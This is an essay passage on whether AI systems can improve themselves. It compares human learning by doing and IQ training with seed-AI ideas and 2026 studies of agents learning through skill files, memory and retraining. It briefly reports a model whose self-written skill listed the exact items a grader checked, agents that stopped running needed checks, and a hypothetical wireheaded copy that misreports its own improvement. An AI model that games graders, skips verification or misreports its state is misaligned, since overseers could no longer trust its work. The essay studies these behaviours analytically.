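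Who benefits from the time saved also matters. A clerk who finds a way to do her work in half the time may be given twice as many invoices. If she looks for that method in her own evenings and the company keeps the benefit, then $n$ is less than 1 from her point of view.

The figure for the copies is also easy to overstate, because $n$ should count only the workers whom the *same* improvement would help. In the sorting trial, about half the seaweed farmers did best with their largest pods and about 30 per cent with their smallest. A search on one farm would therefore have given many of the others the wrong pod size, although learning that pod size matters would have helped nearly all of them. Similarly, if an agent finds a quicker way through one company's accounting program, that may not help a copy at another company.

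An AI, too, may not be in use long enough to benefit from a better method. If its developers replace it after 50 working days and the method is no use to the new model, each copy saves 2.5 hours at most, and a 20-hour search needs more than 16 copies to save more time than it takes. The search would therefore be worthwhile in a large deployment, but not for an agent working alone for one small business.

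### Improvement that belongs to the plant

The routine-work objection describes individuals fairly well, but routine work as a whole has changed a great deal. A clerk today enters invoices into a program that adds them up, checks the tax and stores the supplier's details. Other people, whose job was to improve hers, designed the program, and she probably had no part in it.

The owners of the Swedish steelworks at Horndal made no significant new investment for 15 years, yet output per hour of work rose by about 2 per cent a year, or roughly 35 per cent in total. Kenneth Arrow used this well-known case in 1962 to argue that firms learn simply by producing. The work at Horndal evidently got better over years of routine, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. But we can't tell from the output figures whether the steelworkers became more skilled or the works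 became better organised around them.

Gains from experience tend to look larger in group work. Jovanovic (1995) reports gains ranging from a few per cent in some individual tasks to tenfold in group activities such as assembling airframes. He also warns that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from costly investment. When a factory starts on a new product, it trains the workforce and assigns extra engineers, and the effects last. A tenfold gain may therefore be due in large part to people who worked full-time on producing it. That makes it weaker evidence about the effects of practice, but this hardly matters for the present question, because an AI company could also assign some copies of its AI to improve how the others work.

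The clearest evidence on where knowledge gained on the job is kept comes from *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013), which analysed detailed data from a major car maker's assembly plant. Workers were an important channel for learning at the plant, but they did not retain most of the knowledge themselves. Levitt and colleagues consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

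Suppose a worker notices that a door seal keeps slipping and reports it, and an engineer changes the tool that holds the seal in place. From then on the seal fits, even if the worker leaves and her replacement has never heard of the problem. The worker's own skill hasn't changed, so a psychologist who tested her each year would record a plateau.

The claim that general intelligences seldom redesign their routine tasks is roughly true of a person at a desk but not of a well-run factory. A defender of the objection can reply that general intelligence wasn't enough even in the factory, since improvement took engineers, records and managers who wanted it. That reply is correct about a single AI working alone, but a thousand copies under one owner are much more like the factory, provided the owner sets up a similar system for collecting problems and changing the tools.

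### What a thousand copies would change

An AI's copies can all use a better method that one of them finds, so the time spent searching is almost no obstacle. Learning the method also takes almost no time, at least if the improvement fits into a script or a page of instructions. The pressure of work becomes much easier to escape, because a 20-hour search takes half of one clerk's week but only 0.05 per cent of the weekly hours of a thousand copies working 40 hours each. An owner could still fall into the capability trap by selling every available hour to customers, as human managers do, but would give up very little by reserving time for the search.

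People and machines may fail to look for a variable they haven't noticed even when the inequality shows that a search is worthwhile, because the inequality uses the real chance of success and they can act only on the chance they believe in. Suppose that a thousand copies could each save 10 hours if some detail matters, but all put the chance that it does at one in a thousand. They expect a total saving of 10 hours from a 20-hour search, so they don't look, even if the real chance is one half. One of a thousand farmers might weigh his pods anyway, but copies with the same model weights and instructions may all overlook the same thing.

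Software has an advantage over the farmers, who had no record of their pod sizes, because it can log nearly everything an agent does, including details that nobody thought important at the time. A program can then check every recorded detail against the results, much as the research team did for the farmers, though it will miss anything the log leaves out. If it checks 1,000 details that make no difference, about 50 will look important by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and somebody has to test those again on new work. Even so, this is far more efficient than waiting for someone to wonder whether a detail matters.

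Missing feedback is the hardest of these obstacles to remove by adding copies of the AI. The farmers could weigh their harvest and the commuters could time their trips, so they could compare a new method with the old one after trying it. A lot of office work has no such measure of success. If nobody checks whether a report was useful, a thousand copies can write a hundred thousand reports without learning which way of writing them is better. They could still learn to write reports faster, because speed is easy to measure, but that might make the reports worse.

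Even without these obstacles, the human cases are evidence for only a limited kind of self-improvement. Commuters, farmers and car makers changed their routes, procedures and tools. An AI that improved its work this way would be doing what a good factory does. Horndal's productivity rose 35 per cent in 15 years with almost no new equipment, which was a real achievement but far from the runaway growth Good had in mind.

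## What people cannot change in themselves and software might

The commuters, farmers and car makers changed their methods without changing their brains. Good's argument depends on a mind improving the machinery it thinks with, and even very intelligent people have had little success at that. Either the task is hard for any mind, or people fail because they can't access their own brains. The comparison is with one very able person, such as a leading scientist, because an average person would have little idea what to change.

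### Chiang's IQ argument

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), Ted Chiang asks what recursive self-improvement would look like in people. He uses IQ, a test score scaled to average 100, because believers in an intelligence explosion tend to treat intelligence as a single quantity. Someone with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350. Someone with an IQ of 350 would then solve the harder problem of reaching 400, and so on.

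Chiang argues that if intelligence worked like this, there should already be successes at lower IQs, where the problems are easier. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has raised anyone from 70 to 100. Even if the ability begins at 300, he says, such a person might only be able to raise others to 200, and the process would stop there. In Chalmers's notation, $G'(300)$ would be 200, so the condition that each system can build something better than itself would fail.

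The argument holds only if raising an IQ from 70 to 100 is easier than raising one from 300 to 350. That is doubtful, because repairing a brain that has already developed may be harder than designing a better mind from the start. AI developers can train a new model instead, and over the years they have made models far more capable without becoming more intelligent themselves. So the difficulty Chiang observes may have more to do with brains than with intelligence in general.

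### What schooling does to IQ

People do raise each other's IQ scores to some extent, mostly by running schools. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates of the effect of education, from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. As *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports, an extra year raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the results by type of study:

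| One more year of education | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | 5.23 IQ points |
| Staying in basic education a year longer | 2.06 IQ points |
| An additional year of higher education | 1.20 IQ points |

The first estimate comes from cut-off dates for starting school. Two children born a few months apart can be a year apart in schooling, though they hardly differ otherwise. Studies of the second type use reforms such as Norway's, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas between 1955 and 1972. More than 100,000 Norwegian men took an IQ test at 19, when they entered military service. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* puts their gain at 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling.

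The estimate for higher education is the least reliable. Researchers typically compare people who had the same IQ score before some of them went to university. But IQ scores contain errors, and those who went were probably a little more able than their scores showed. *A formal model* questions whether higher education raises intelligence at all.

At Norway's rate, closing Chiang's gap of 30 points would take about eight extra years of school, and probably more, since later years seem to add less. Chiang could also reply that school gives people better tools, not better brains. He points out that multiplication is easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, but that nobody becomes more intelligent by using them. Similarly, *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes the main purpose of schooling as teaching knowledge and skills, which can give people better strategies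 for reasoning tests. But it leaves open the possibility that schooling also changes the brain.

### Training working memory

Psychologists have also tried to improve underlying mental abilities more directly. People use working memory to hold a few things in mind and manipulate them, as when multiplying 23 by 7 without paper. Because reasoning seems to depend on working memory, many researchers hoped that exercising it would raise intelligence.

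Working memory training has had disappointing results. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies, which compared people who trained with people who did some other activity. Training raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones, and by about 0.3 on other tests of working memory. On tests more or less related to intelligence, such as reading comprehension and arithmetic, the average gain was less than 0.1, the equivalent of 1.5 IQ points.

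*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports a trial of the best-known exercise, the dual n-back. The player follows two streams of items, usually positions on a screen and spoken letters, and says when either matches the one a set number of steps earlier. One group of young adults did 20 sessions of the dual n-back, a second did 20 sessions of a different attention task, and a third did no training. The first two groups got much better at their own exercises and were still better six months later, but neither improved on anything else. *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects* also found no improvement in children's intelligence, though the children improved for a time on another test of working memory.

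Some reviewers still read the evidence as favourable. *Reliable gains?* argues that the studies behind one positive meta-analysis were too small to be trusted. But the negative results are limited too, because a typical course of training lasted only 10 or 12 hours. A school year has about 1,000 hours of lessons and raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. At that rate, 10 hours would add at most a twentieth of a point, which no study could detect. The trials show that this kind of exercise does not raise intelligence quickly, but they provide little evidence about what years of it would do.

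### Yudkowsky's seed AI

School and brain training reach the brain only through the eyes and ears. Nobody can open a brain, change some connections and see whether the person thinks better. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky based his case for rapid self-improvement largely on this difference between brains and software. He imagined a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and improve its own code. In a chapter that Gizmodo quotes, he wrote that an AI could "rewrite its code from scratch".

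He explained how this might work in a 2008 post called *Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose an AI stores and retrieves its memories with some algorithm, and somebody asks it to write a better one. For the AI, this is an ordinary programming task. But if it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and do all its later work with a better memory, including work on its own code. A neuroscientist who discovered how to build a better memory would still have to use her old one.

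Yudkowsky compared the difference to that between spending interest and reinvesting it. A bond that pays $10 a year brings in $100 over ten years if the owner spends the interest, but if she buys more bonds with it, her yearly income grows. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he concluded that a capable process applied to itself should either stall or take off very quickly, and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

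A simple equation makes this conclusion easier to examine, although Yudkowsky doubted that such equations could describe a real AI. Let $y$ be the system's ability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y^{p}$$

where $k$ sets the pace and $p$ describes how much extra ability helps with finding the next improvement. If $p = 1$, ability grows like compound interest. If $p$ is greater than 1, it reaches infinity in a finite time, so the equation must break down before then. But for any $p$ between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing without stalling or exploding. With $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, $k = 1$ and a starting ability of 1, it reaches 36 after ten years and 121 after twenty. A steady course therefore doesn't require a lucky coincidence, only moderately diminishing returns.

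Self-improvement can stall, as in Yampolskiy's example of a program that speeds up its own code until there is nothing left to gain. Chiang and Yudkowsky both use a real program of this kind, the optimizing compiler, which translates other programs into fast machine code. It can work on its whole source code but speeds itself up only once, because it has no way to find better methods of compiling. Both agree that a program needs the ability to come up with new ideas as well as access to its own code.

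### What access would make possible

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes the benefits of access for any mind that runs on a computer, including uploads, which are hypothetical software copies of human minds.

A mind that can read its own source code, and perhaps its design documents, can look for parts of itself that waste time or memory. In the simplest case, it finds a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it uses and switches to that version. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But people invented those algorithms, and a mind may have few parts that could be improved nearly that much.

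Copying allows a mind to experiment on itself. Suppose one in a thousand possible changes to a brain would help and most of the others would do harm. A surgeon with one patient should not try any of them, but a program could make a thousand copies of itself, try a different change in each, test them all, keep the best and delete the rest. It would not need to know why the change worked. Sotala warns that some changes could cause problems that appear only much later, so the tests would have to be long and demanding.

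Saved copies also make mistakes reversible, since a program that damages itself can go back to an earlier version. Sotala mentions that the owner of an uploaded worker could save a copy while the worker was fresh and motivated, and return to it whenever the worker got tired. This would be grim for the worker, but it would remove one of the main reasons people stop practising.

A software mind could edit out boredom and fatigue. This risks *wireheading*, in which a mind changes itself so that its goals seem to be met when they aren't. In Sotala's example, an uploaded human mind that worries about its friends dying gives itself the delusion that they will always be alive. Afterwards it may not want to undo the change.

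A mind could also add parts it never had. Programmers read code with brains that evolved for other purposes. Sotala repeats Yudkowsky's suggestion of a "codic cortex", a module that would recognise when two differently written programs do the same thing, much as human vision recognises a blue object as blue in yellow or red light. A module for designing other modules would be especially valuable.

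Chiang cautions that specialised modules may be very efficient without helping much with the general work of inventing new modules. The analogy is with compilers for very specialised programming languages, which can match or beat human programmers. The compiler for Halide, a language only for image processing, does excellent work, but it can't compile itself because Halide lacks the features for writing a compiler.

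Finally, software can run on more processors, whereas a brain can't get bigger. The benefit depends on how much of the work can be divided up. If a fraction $f$ can be, then $n$ processors make it faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If 95 per cent of the work can be divided among processors, a thousand of them do it about 20 times as fast as one, and a million are hardly any faster. Sotala notes that extra processors might still let a mind consider more things at once.

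He concedes that nearly all the advantages apart from hardware and copying depend on minds being "sufficiently modifiable".

### Weights that nobody wrote

Yudkowsky's seed AI consists of code that people wrote to be understood, but nobody decides what any particular weight in a language model is for. A model with 100 billion weights fits in a 200-gigabyte file, at two bytes per weight. Anyone who has the file can read every number in it, but they wouldn't know which ones to change to make the model better at planning.

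Biologists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but they still can't fully explain how it behaves. Chiang cites this as a reason to doubt that people, who have about 86 billion neurons, will understand themselves. Similarly, researchers can have all of a model's weights without understanding the model. A model is easier to study than a worm, though, because researchers can record everything that happens in the network, switch off any part of it, and run it again from exactly the same state.

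Sotala anticipated this difficulty. He asked whether general intelligence follows from a compact theory, as gravity does from relativity, or is more like a Swiss army knife of separate tricks. If it is a collection of tricks, improving any one part may not make the whole mind much better, and progress might be slow.

Still, ordinary training improves a model's weights without anyone having to understand them. A model with permission to start a training run could use the same method on itself, but it would have to supply suitable exercises and a way of marking the answers.

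The forum essay *AI self-improvement is possible* lists several other ways for one system to modify a neural network. It can adjust the settings of the training algorithm, change how parts of the network connect, choose what the network should learn to imitate, or give it tools such as a database. It can also use a second network to produce the first network's weights directly. This comes closest to a mind rewriting itself, but according to the essay, researchers have struggled to make it work well.

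The essay also argues that people already modify their own neural systems on purpose. Someone learning a new game might begin by pretending that it is a game she knows, which the essay describes as copying a set of trained connections and then retraining the copy. This seems to overstate her control. She can choose what to imagine and practise, but if her brain does make such a copy, she can't inspect it, or delete it if it gives her bad habits.

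The need for retraining would also slow self-improvement. A programmer can replace one function in a hand-written program and test the result within minutes, but testing a new architecture requires a full training run. If a run takes two months and a laboratory has enough chips for one run at a time, it can test only six changes a year. Researchers can try ideas on small models first, but some ideas that help a small model don't help a large one. Training an existing model further takes much less time and computing, but researchers can't easily use it to test a new architecture.

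Adding units has the same problem. Nobody knows how to give a person 80 per cent more neurons, while an AI could, in about a minute, specify a version of itself with 80 per cent more units in every layer. But the AI would gain little from the new units until they were trained.

### Whether better access would be enough

The ability to modify oneself also helps only if one uses it well. In an online discussion of self-improving AI, one participant guessed that more than 99 per cent of people who could alter their own neurons would wirehead or accidentally lobotomise themselves. In this view, people are bad at optimising other systems too, so brains aren't the main obstacle. An AI with human-level judgement might do no better, even if its code were easy to edit.

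Another participant roughly estimated that about 75 per cent of human-level AIs would modify themselves, 95 per cent of those would make a backup first, and half of the methods for comparing versions would keep good changes and reject bad ones. The product is about 36 per cent. The figures are guesses, but the point about backups is good. People who experiment on their brains need to know in advance which changes are safe, whereas an AI with a backup only needs to recognise a bad change afterwards, which is usually much easier.

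An AI that tests changes on a copy of itself shouldn't rely on the copy's own judgment of them. A wireheaded copy would report feeling better than ever, just as a heroin user may not want to stop. The unmodified version should therefore compare the two, using results that the copy can't influence. For an agent that enters invoices, it could count the errors in a fresh batch. Backups would help much less for an agent that gives career advice, because the results might take years to appear.

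Small changes could also add up. If the AI compares each version only with the one before, it could accept a hundred tiny losses of judgement without noticing any of them. It would do better to keep the original and compare every new version with it.

### What still holds for a trained network

Several advantages that Yudkowsky and Sotala described apply to language models, but others apply only to programs that someone wrote in readable code.

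| Kind of access | Person | Hand-written program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole mind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Return to an earlier version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test a change on a copy | No | Yes, usually cheaply | Cheaply for instructions and tools, at great cost for a new architecture |
| Find a fault by reading | Hardly at all | Often, if the code is clear | In the training code and scaffolding, but rarely in the weights |
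| Change one part and leave the rest alone | Only crudely, with drugs or surgery | Usually | Usually for scaffolding, but rarely for weights |

Developers can copy a trained network, test a change and undo any damage, even if they don't understand how it works. People can't do any of this with their brains. This makes Chiang's IQ argument weak evidence about AI, because the people with an IQ of 160 who failed to raise anyone's IQ from 70 to 100 had no copies to practise on and no way to start again.

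The idea of a seed AI that examines its own mind, finds the flaws and fixes them in an afternoon doesn't apply to language models. A language model can revise its scaffolding in a similar way, but better training code helps it only after another slow and expensive training run. The developers also control the files and the chips, and a model that answers questions over the internet usually can't access its own weights unless somebody gives it permission.

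## How present AI systems learn from their own work

A model without access to its own weights can still learn from its work if the scaffolding saves some of it for later tasks. The fairest human comparison is an employee of ordinary competence in the first months of a job.

Suppose a clerk starts at a company on Monday. She can do accounts, but she doesn't know that one supplier always bills delivery twice, or that her manager hates abbreviations. By the third month she has learned hundreds of such things, most of them without trying. An AI agent starts with far more general knowledge and may work faster than she does on the first morning. But if it retains nothing from its work, it will have no more information about the company in the third month than it had on Monday.

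*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-time scaling, such as making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best, from test-time learning, in which a system's experience at work makes a more lasting change to its prompts, memory or weights. The survey excludes records that a developer only saves for a later training run, because they don't improve the agent while it is working.

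### Three places to keep a lesson

| Place | What goes in | What stays | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text in front of the model (its context) | Past attempts, results and corrections | The full record | Until the session ends or newer text pushes it out | Space runs out, or the model copies a bad example |
| Files of notes and skills | Lessons that a model or a person writes down | A short version | Until somebody edits or deletes the file | The notes are wrong or out of date, or the agent never opens them |
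| The weights | Many examples or scored attempts | A changed tendency to respond, with no record of its source | Until later training overwrites it | Old abilities get worse |

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the limit is a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the record of one job takes up 20,000, there is room for 50 jobs. A busy agent could fill that in a day. (The numbers are invented.)

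Agent developers use the word "skill" for a folder with a page of instructions and sometimes scripts or worked examples. The agent normally sees a one-line description of each skill and opens the folder if the description looks relevant. Since a skill is only text and code, a different model can use it too.

The training run that changes the weights can be small. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones.

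### How new training erases old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is a network's loss of old abilities when its weights are trained on new material. Suppose a network with three weights must output how many days a company has to pay each of two suppliers, 30 for Abbott and 60 for Bell. The weight $u$ is used for both suppliers, $a$ only for Abbott and $b$ only for Bell, so the network's answers are $u + a$ and $u + b$. Training corrects each error by splitting the correction equally between the two weights that produced the answer.

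| Latest training | $u$ | $a$ | $b$ | Answer for Abbott | Answer for Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abbott | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Bell | 37.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 60 |

The network now gives the right answer for Bell but a badly wrong one for Abbott, although Abbott's terms never changed, because training on Bell changed the weight that the two suppliers share. The network can represent both facts, since $u = 30$, $a = 0$ and $b = 30$ gives the right answer for both suppliers. If training keeps alternating between them, the weights approach those values, and the error for Abbott shrinks by three-quarters with each round.

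One standard remedy for this forgetting is to keep mixing old examples into the new training. This works, but someone has to store the old examples and pay to train on them again. Developers can't simply remove the shared weights, because they also let the model apply a lesson about one supplier to the next. A notes file avoids the problem, because adding a line about Bell doesn't change the line about Abbott.

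Researchers described this interference in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), and they still disagree about how well new training methods prevent it. One popular method is self-distillation, in which the same model acts as both teacher and pupil. The teacher receives the task along with a worked example or feedback on a failed attempt, while the pupil receives only the task. Training then moves the pupil's answers towards the teacher's. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher demonstrations, and a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

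The results are less consistent when the model learns from its own attempts. The usual alternative to self-distillation is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries a task several times and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that self-distillation gave a better balance than GRPO between learning a new programming task and keeping old abilities. But when Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the same self-distillation method in continual training, in *Denser ≠ Better*, it caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapsed, partly because teacher and pupil reinforced each other's errors. They think the method works when the teacher is stable and its guidance reliable. An agent that has just started an unfamiliar job may not have such a teacher.

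### SEAL, a model that writes its own study notes

Students often learn more by rewriting a lecture in their own words than by rereading it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar method on a language model. In its system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of facts that follow from the passage. Training on the self-edit changes the model's weights, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If it does well, further training makes the model more likely to write self-edits of that kind.

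Zweiger and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion weights two rounds of this reward training on 50 passages from a standard reading test. They then compared different study materials, first training on one passage at a time and then on 200 passages in a single run.

| Material the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
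| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and notes by the same model before reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and notes by the model after reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training the model on the passage alone taught it almost nothing. Training it on its own notes about the passage worked better, and practice at writing notes improved the results further, bringing this small model about level with GPT-4.1 on single passages. So the model got better at part of its own method of learning, which most of the clerks and commuters in earlier sections never tried to do.

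In a second experiment, a model with only 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, for example whether to add rotated copies and how many times to go through the material. After reward training, the share of its choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so this was a rise from 8 successes to 29 out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people.

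SEAL falls far short of a worker who learns on the job. Every passage came with questions and correct answers, which are rarely available in office work. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing a round of 250 one at a time would take two to three hours. As the model learned more passages, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. People still designed the rule that turned self-edits into new weights. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains, a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but SEAL's were limited to training data and settings.

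### Skills by people and skills by models

Most agents at work today learn through files, if they learn at all. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether skill files help. It used 87 realistic tasks, such as building a spreadsheet or detecting a network intrusion, each with a program to check the result. Each of 18 combinations of model and agent program attempted every task three times with human-written skills and three times without.

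The human skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gains were largest where tasks needed specialist knowledge that the model didn't apply. In one task, agents had to find monitoring stations at risk of flooding. Agents without a skill improvised their statistical methods and succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for agents given a skill that named the method the US Geological Survey uses.

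For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also asked the model to write the skills itself. A fresh copy of the model then attempted the task with those files.

| Agent program and model | No skills | Skills by the model | Skills by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

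The models did worse with their own advice than with none, but they wrote that advice before doing the work. Their instructions were to look at the task and not to solve it directly. They had no experience of the work, like a new clerk asked to write the department's manual on her first morning. This makes the result weaker evidence against self-improving agents than it first appears.

Li and colleagues examined 12 runs, mostly those with extreme gaps between conditions, to see what had gone wrong. In 10 of them, the second copy never opened the files. In another, writing the skill used up the time meant for the task. In one skill, the model stated very confidently that a 3D scan was in millimetres, which made the agent's answer off by a factor of a thousand, although the benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept that reading too. The clearest success hardly counted as learning, because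 the model wrote its advice in the same environment as the grading and listed the exact items the checker looked for.

The size of the deficit varies. *SoK* (2026) reports an earlier result from the same benchmark, in which models scored only 1.3 percentage points lower with skills they had written than with no skills. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the model wrote each skill for one known task and used it immediately, so the comparison doesn't test whether models can build a library for work they haven't seen.

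Better procedures for producing skills give much better results. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that automatically optimises a generic skill. Agents with the optimised skills passed 60.7 per cent of tasks, against 56.4 per cent with human-written skills, 42.9 per cent with skills that the model simply wrote for itself and 45.5 per cent with none. (These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, the tasks have changed between versions of the benchmark.) So models can produce instructions as useful as a specialist's, but apparently not from their existing knowledge alone.

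### Learning from finished work

Several 2026 systems write their notes after the job, when they have a record to learn from. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes one that IBM has put into its own products. After each job it extracts one to three short lessons from the record, and it later merges similar lessons into guidelines. With all 191 guidelines, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more of the tasks in a benchmark of everyday computer work. The best number of guidelines depended on the model, and strong models kept improving as the list grew.

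Feedback from ordinary work can be enough for AI agents to improve. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights received verdicts on their results and corrections afterwards, and stored what they learned outside the model. One model succeeded 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed set of reference documents. The agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks that they had previously failed. The stored lessons helped other models too, whereas a clerk who leaves a job takes most of what she has learned with her.

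However, some lessons don't transfer well to other work. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 382 workplace tasks from six professions. One round of revision raised scores by 3.7 to 6.7 points, but some skills became so specific to one role that they no longer helped in another.

A higher score late in a series of tasks doesn't prove that an agent has learned, because the later tasks may be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same tasks, once with its memory and once starting fresh every time. Their measure is

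$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $r$ is the average score and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the best possible one. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 fresh and 55 with memory has a gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent.

The best system in the main comparison gained 25.4 per cent, and it was also the simplest. It kept the whole transcript of its earlier work in the context of the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the same model had to condense its experience into a notepad, the gain fell to 18.2 per cent. A more elaborate system, which maintained a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6 per cent and cost more to run than any other. Summaries seem to lose details that matter later, but a full transcript eventually becomes too long for the context window.

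In one test by Asawa and colleagues, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with strange table names. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats. The researchers often saw agents stick to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The older doctors who kept believing in a discredited heart treatment had a similar problem, but they had not read the trial.

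### Text against weights on the same tasks

Studies of notes and studies of training usually use different models and tasks, so their gains are hard to compare. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods directly, using one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 109 tasks in four settings: a software project, an office-style set of apps, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. The agent worked through the tasks one after another, in five different orders. It made 16 attempts at each task before learning from it, and only these attempts counted, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

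With no learning, the agent succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. Training the weights with GRPO raised this to 37.0 per cent, while self-distillation lowered it slightly to 27.1 per cent. Keeping records of past attempts in the context raised it to 49.4 per cent, and the best combination of records and GRPO reached 51.6 per cent.

The records also made the agent quicker. It stopped looking up how the apps worked and searched the software project less, just as an experienced clerk no longer asks where the credit notes are. But it also began to skip checks that each new task needed. On the financial database, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries first. Adding GRPO restored many of these checks while keeping lookups low, presumably because attempts that skipped the checks earned less reward.

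This resembles the way human skills become automatic, with the same benefit and the same danger. But anyone can use a log to count the checks an agent skipped, and a little training on the results can restore them, neither of which is possible for a driver who brakes too late.

The advantage of text over weights may not hold everywhere. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that on an adversarial task, weight updates carried over better to later cases and led to less forgetting than learning in context. Mirtaheri and colleagues used short series of 21 to 44 tasks, and on the longest, GRPO alone did slightly better than records alone. A clerk can process that many invoices in a morning, and we updates might well do better over a year of such work.

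### Can an agent grow into a job?

In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made this problem the centre of his case that human-level AI was not close. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for the podcast with language models, and thought the models lacked something basic. He believed this, rather than stodgy management, was why large companies had not used them to transform their work. He argued that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than because they build up context, study their failures and pick up small improvements as they go.

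He compared the use of written notes to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one attempt. The first student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play from scratch. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

In October 2025 Patel published an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy titled "AGI is still a decade away". Karpathy also complained that you can't just tell an agent something and expect it to remember. But he saw this as one of several weaknesses, including poor use of computers, and expected that fixing them all would take about ten years.

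In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler replied that the limits Patel described exist only for people who don't fully use the tools, and that a hundred hours of tinkering wasn't much. The 2026 results partly support this reply, because the same model can do far better or slightly worse depending on how its memory works. But the reply also supports part of Patel's point, because a new clerk can remember last week without anyone practicing for a hundred hours to set her up.

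Others think that frequent retraining will be enough. Developers release new models every few months and could train them on the lessons of previous ones. That should work for things many customers share, such as a new tax form. It can't do much for the manager who hates abbreviations, and many companies wouldn't let their records be used to train a shared model. A developer could train separate weights for each company, but would then have to check whether each set had lost any abilities.

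Patel's saxophone objection applies to some jobs more than others. Playing an instrument is hard to put into words, but an agent can write the name of a statistical method or the quirks of a database in one line of a file. Much office work relies on knowledge that is easy to write down, which is why skill files help so much. Judging when a client is unhappy is probably more like playing the saxophone, and an agent may need changes to its weights to learn it.

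*Continual Learning Exam*, which more than 50 specialists helped to write, is the largest test of learning over a series of professional assignments. It has 120 tasks, each made up of five assignments in the same role, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The agents kept their files between assignments, but their weights did not change. After a failure, they got feedback and one more try. The best of the 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of all the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

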